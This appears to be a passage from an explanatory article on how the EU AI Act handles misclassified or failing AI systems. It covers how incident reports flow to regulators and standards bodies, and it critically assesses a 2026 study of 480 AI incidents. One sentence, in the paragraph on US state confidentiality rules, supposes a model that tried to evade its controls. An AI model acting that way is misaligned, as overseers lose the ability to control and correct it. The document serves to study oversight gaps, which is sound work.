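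Suppose the CV formatter from the earlier example starts to judge which experience is relevant to the job, but is still registered in the EU database as exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If a rejected applicant complains, the authority can examine the current product and order its provider to complete the conformity assessment it skipped.

Article 80 is less useful against a provider that never claimed the exemption because it decided that its system's use wasn't on the list. The authority would have to rely on its general powers under Article 79 over systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It can evaluate such a system and require the provider to correct or withdraw it, normally allowing no more than 15 working days. Because the provider's system isn't in the database, the case will probably begin with a complaint or a news report.

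A correct classification and a successful assessment don't protect a system permanently. Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, an authority can require action against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This lets the authority respond to a danger that legislators, standards bodies and the assessor all missed.

### Does the information reach those who write the tests and lists?

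In the EU, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. The Commission also maintains Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Before adding a use to the list, it must consider how much harm that use has already caused, including harm described in reports to authorities.

Article 73 requires reports only on systems already classified as high-risk. If landlords began screening tenants with a kind of AI that isn't on the high-risk list, its providers wouldn't have to report the families it wrongly turned away. The Commission will therefore receive the least data on the uses it might need to add to the list. For medical devices, providers use the AI Act's procedure only to report breaches of fundamental rights, while deaths and injuries go through the existing medical device system. Officials who want to know how often diagnostic AI harms patients will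 have to combine the two sets of reports.

Information about failures has a narrower route to the people who write technical standards. When an authority restricts a system, it must tell the Commission and the other EU countries whether the failure came from a shortcoming in a harmonised standard. If another country or the Commission challenges the restriction and the Commission finds it justified, the Commission must start the EU's procedure for objecting to the standard. This can correct a bad test method, but only after a formal enforcement case. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to pass individual incident reports to the committee that drafts the standards.

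Information about frontier models has spread faster through informal routes. Bastians and Herbosch link to an August investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, which also designs tests of dangerous capabilities. According to Uuk, the AI Office presented a review of recent developments, including incidents, to the Act's Advisory Forum in November. Its members come from companies and civil society, and they can advise the Commission but can't change a test or a list themselves.

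Arnold and Llerena add that some US state laws restrict how officials can share what companies tell them about the internal use of models. A state agency could learn that a model had tried to evade its controls but be unable to tell a federal team that tests for the same behaviour. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but it can also prevent testers elsewhere from using these reports to improve their tests.

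### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure how often monitoring and reporting work when an AI system fails. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept incidents from 2020 to 2026. Removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases left 480 incidents.

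They compared these incidents with provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US risk management framework. Software searched the incident reports for keywords and checked other recorded details, such as how people discovered the problem. It then labelled each incident, under each applicable provision, as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

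In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. They found no evidence of a report in 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied Article 73's reporting duty. In 57.5% of all incidents, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, but mostly after the harm had become public. Companies' internal monitoring detected only 24 incidents. The rate of full or partial compliance with Article 72 was 87.5% for those 24 and 5.3% for the other 456.

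That last comparison can't establish how much internal monitoring would improve compliance with Article 72, because Mumtaz and colleagues measured compliance partly by how an incident was discovered. An incident that internal monitoring had detected was therefore likely to count as compliant from the start. They warn that companies with internal monitoring may also be better run in other ways, but this doesn't remove the overlap between the two measures.

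The figures also don't measure how often companies broke the law. The monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so no provider had to comply with them in the years studied. The software could find only what the public reports mentioned, and journalists rarely describe a company's monitoring system, even if it has one. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from proven violations in their method, but some of their conclusions treat missing evidence as missing safeguards. They leave comparing their automated labels with experts' judgements to future research.

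Public databases omit many of the problems that companies find internally. Suppose companies discover 800 of 1,000 incidents and outsiders discover the other 200. If all 200 become public but only 40 of the 800 do, a database will contain 240 incidents, and internal monitoring will account for 17% of them even though it found 80% of all incidents. The 5% in the study could therefore be far too low.

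The study is still useful evidence that outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detect most of the failures that become public. To find out how well companies' own monitoring works, researchers would need data on the incidents that companies found and fixed before anyone else noticed. Mandatory reports could supply some of these cases, if authorities publish enough detail for outsiders to count them.
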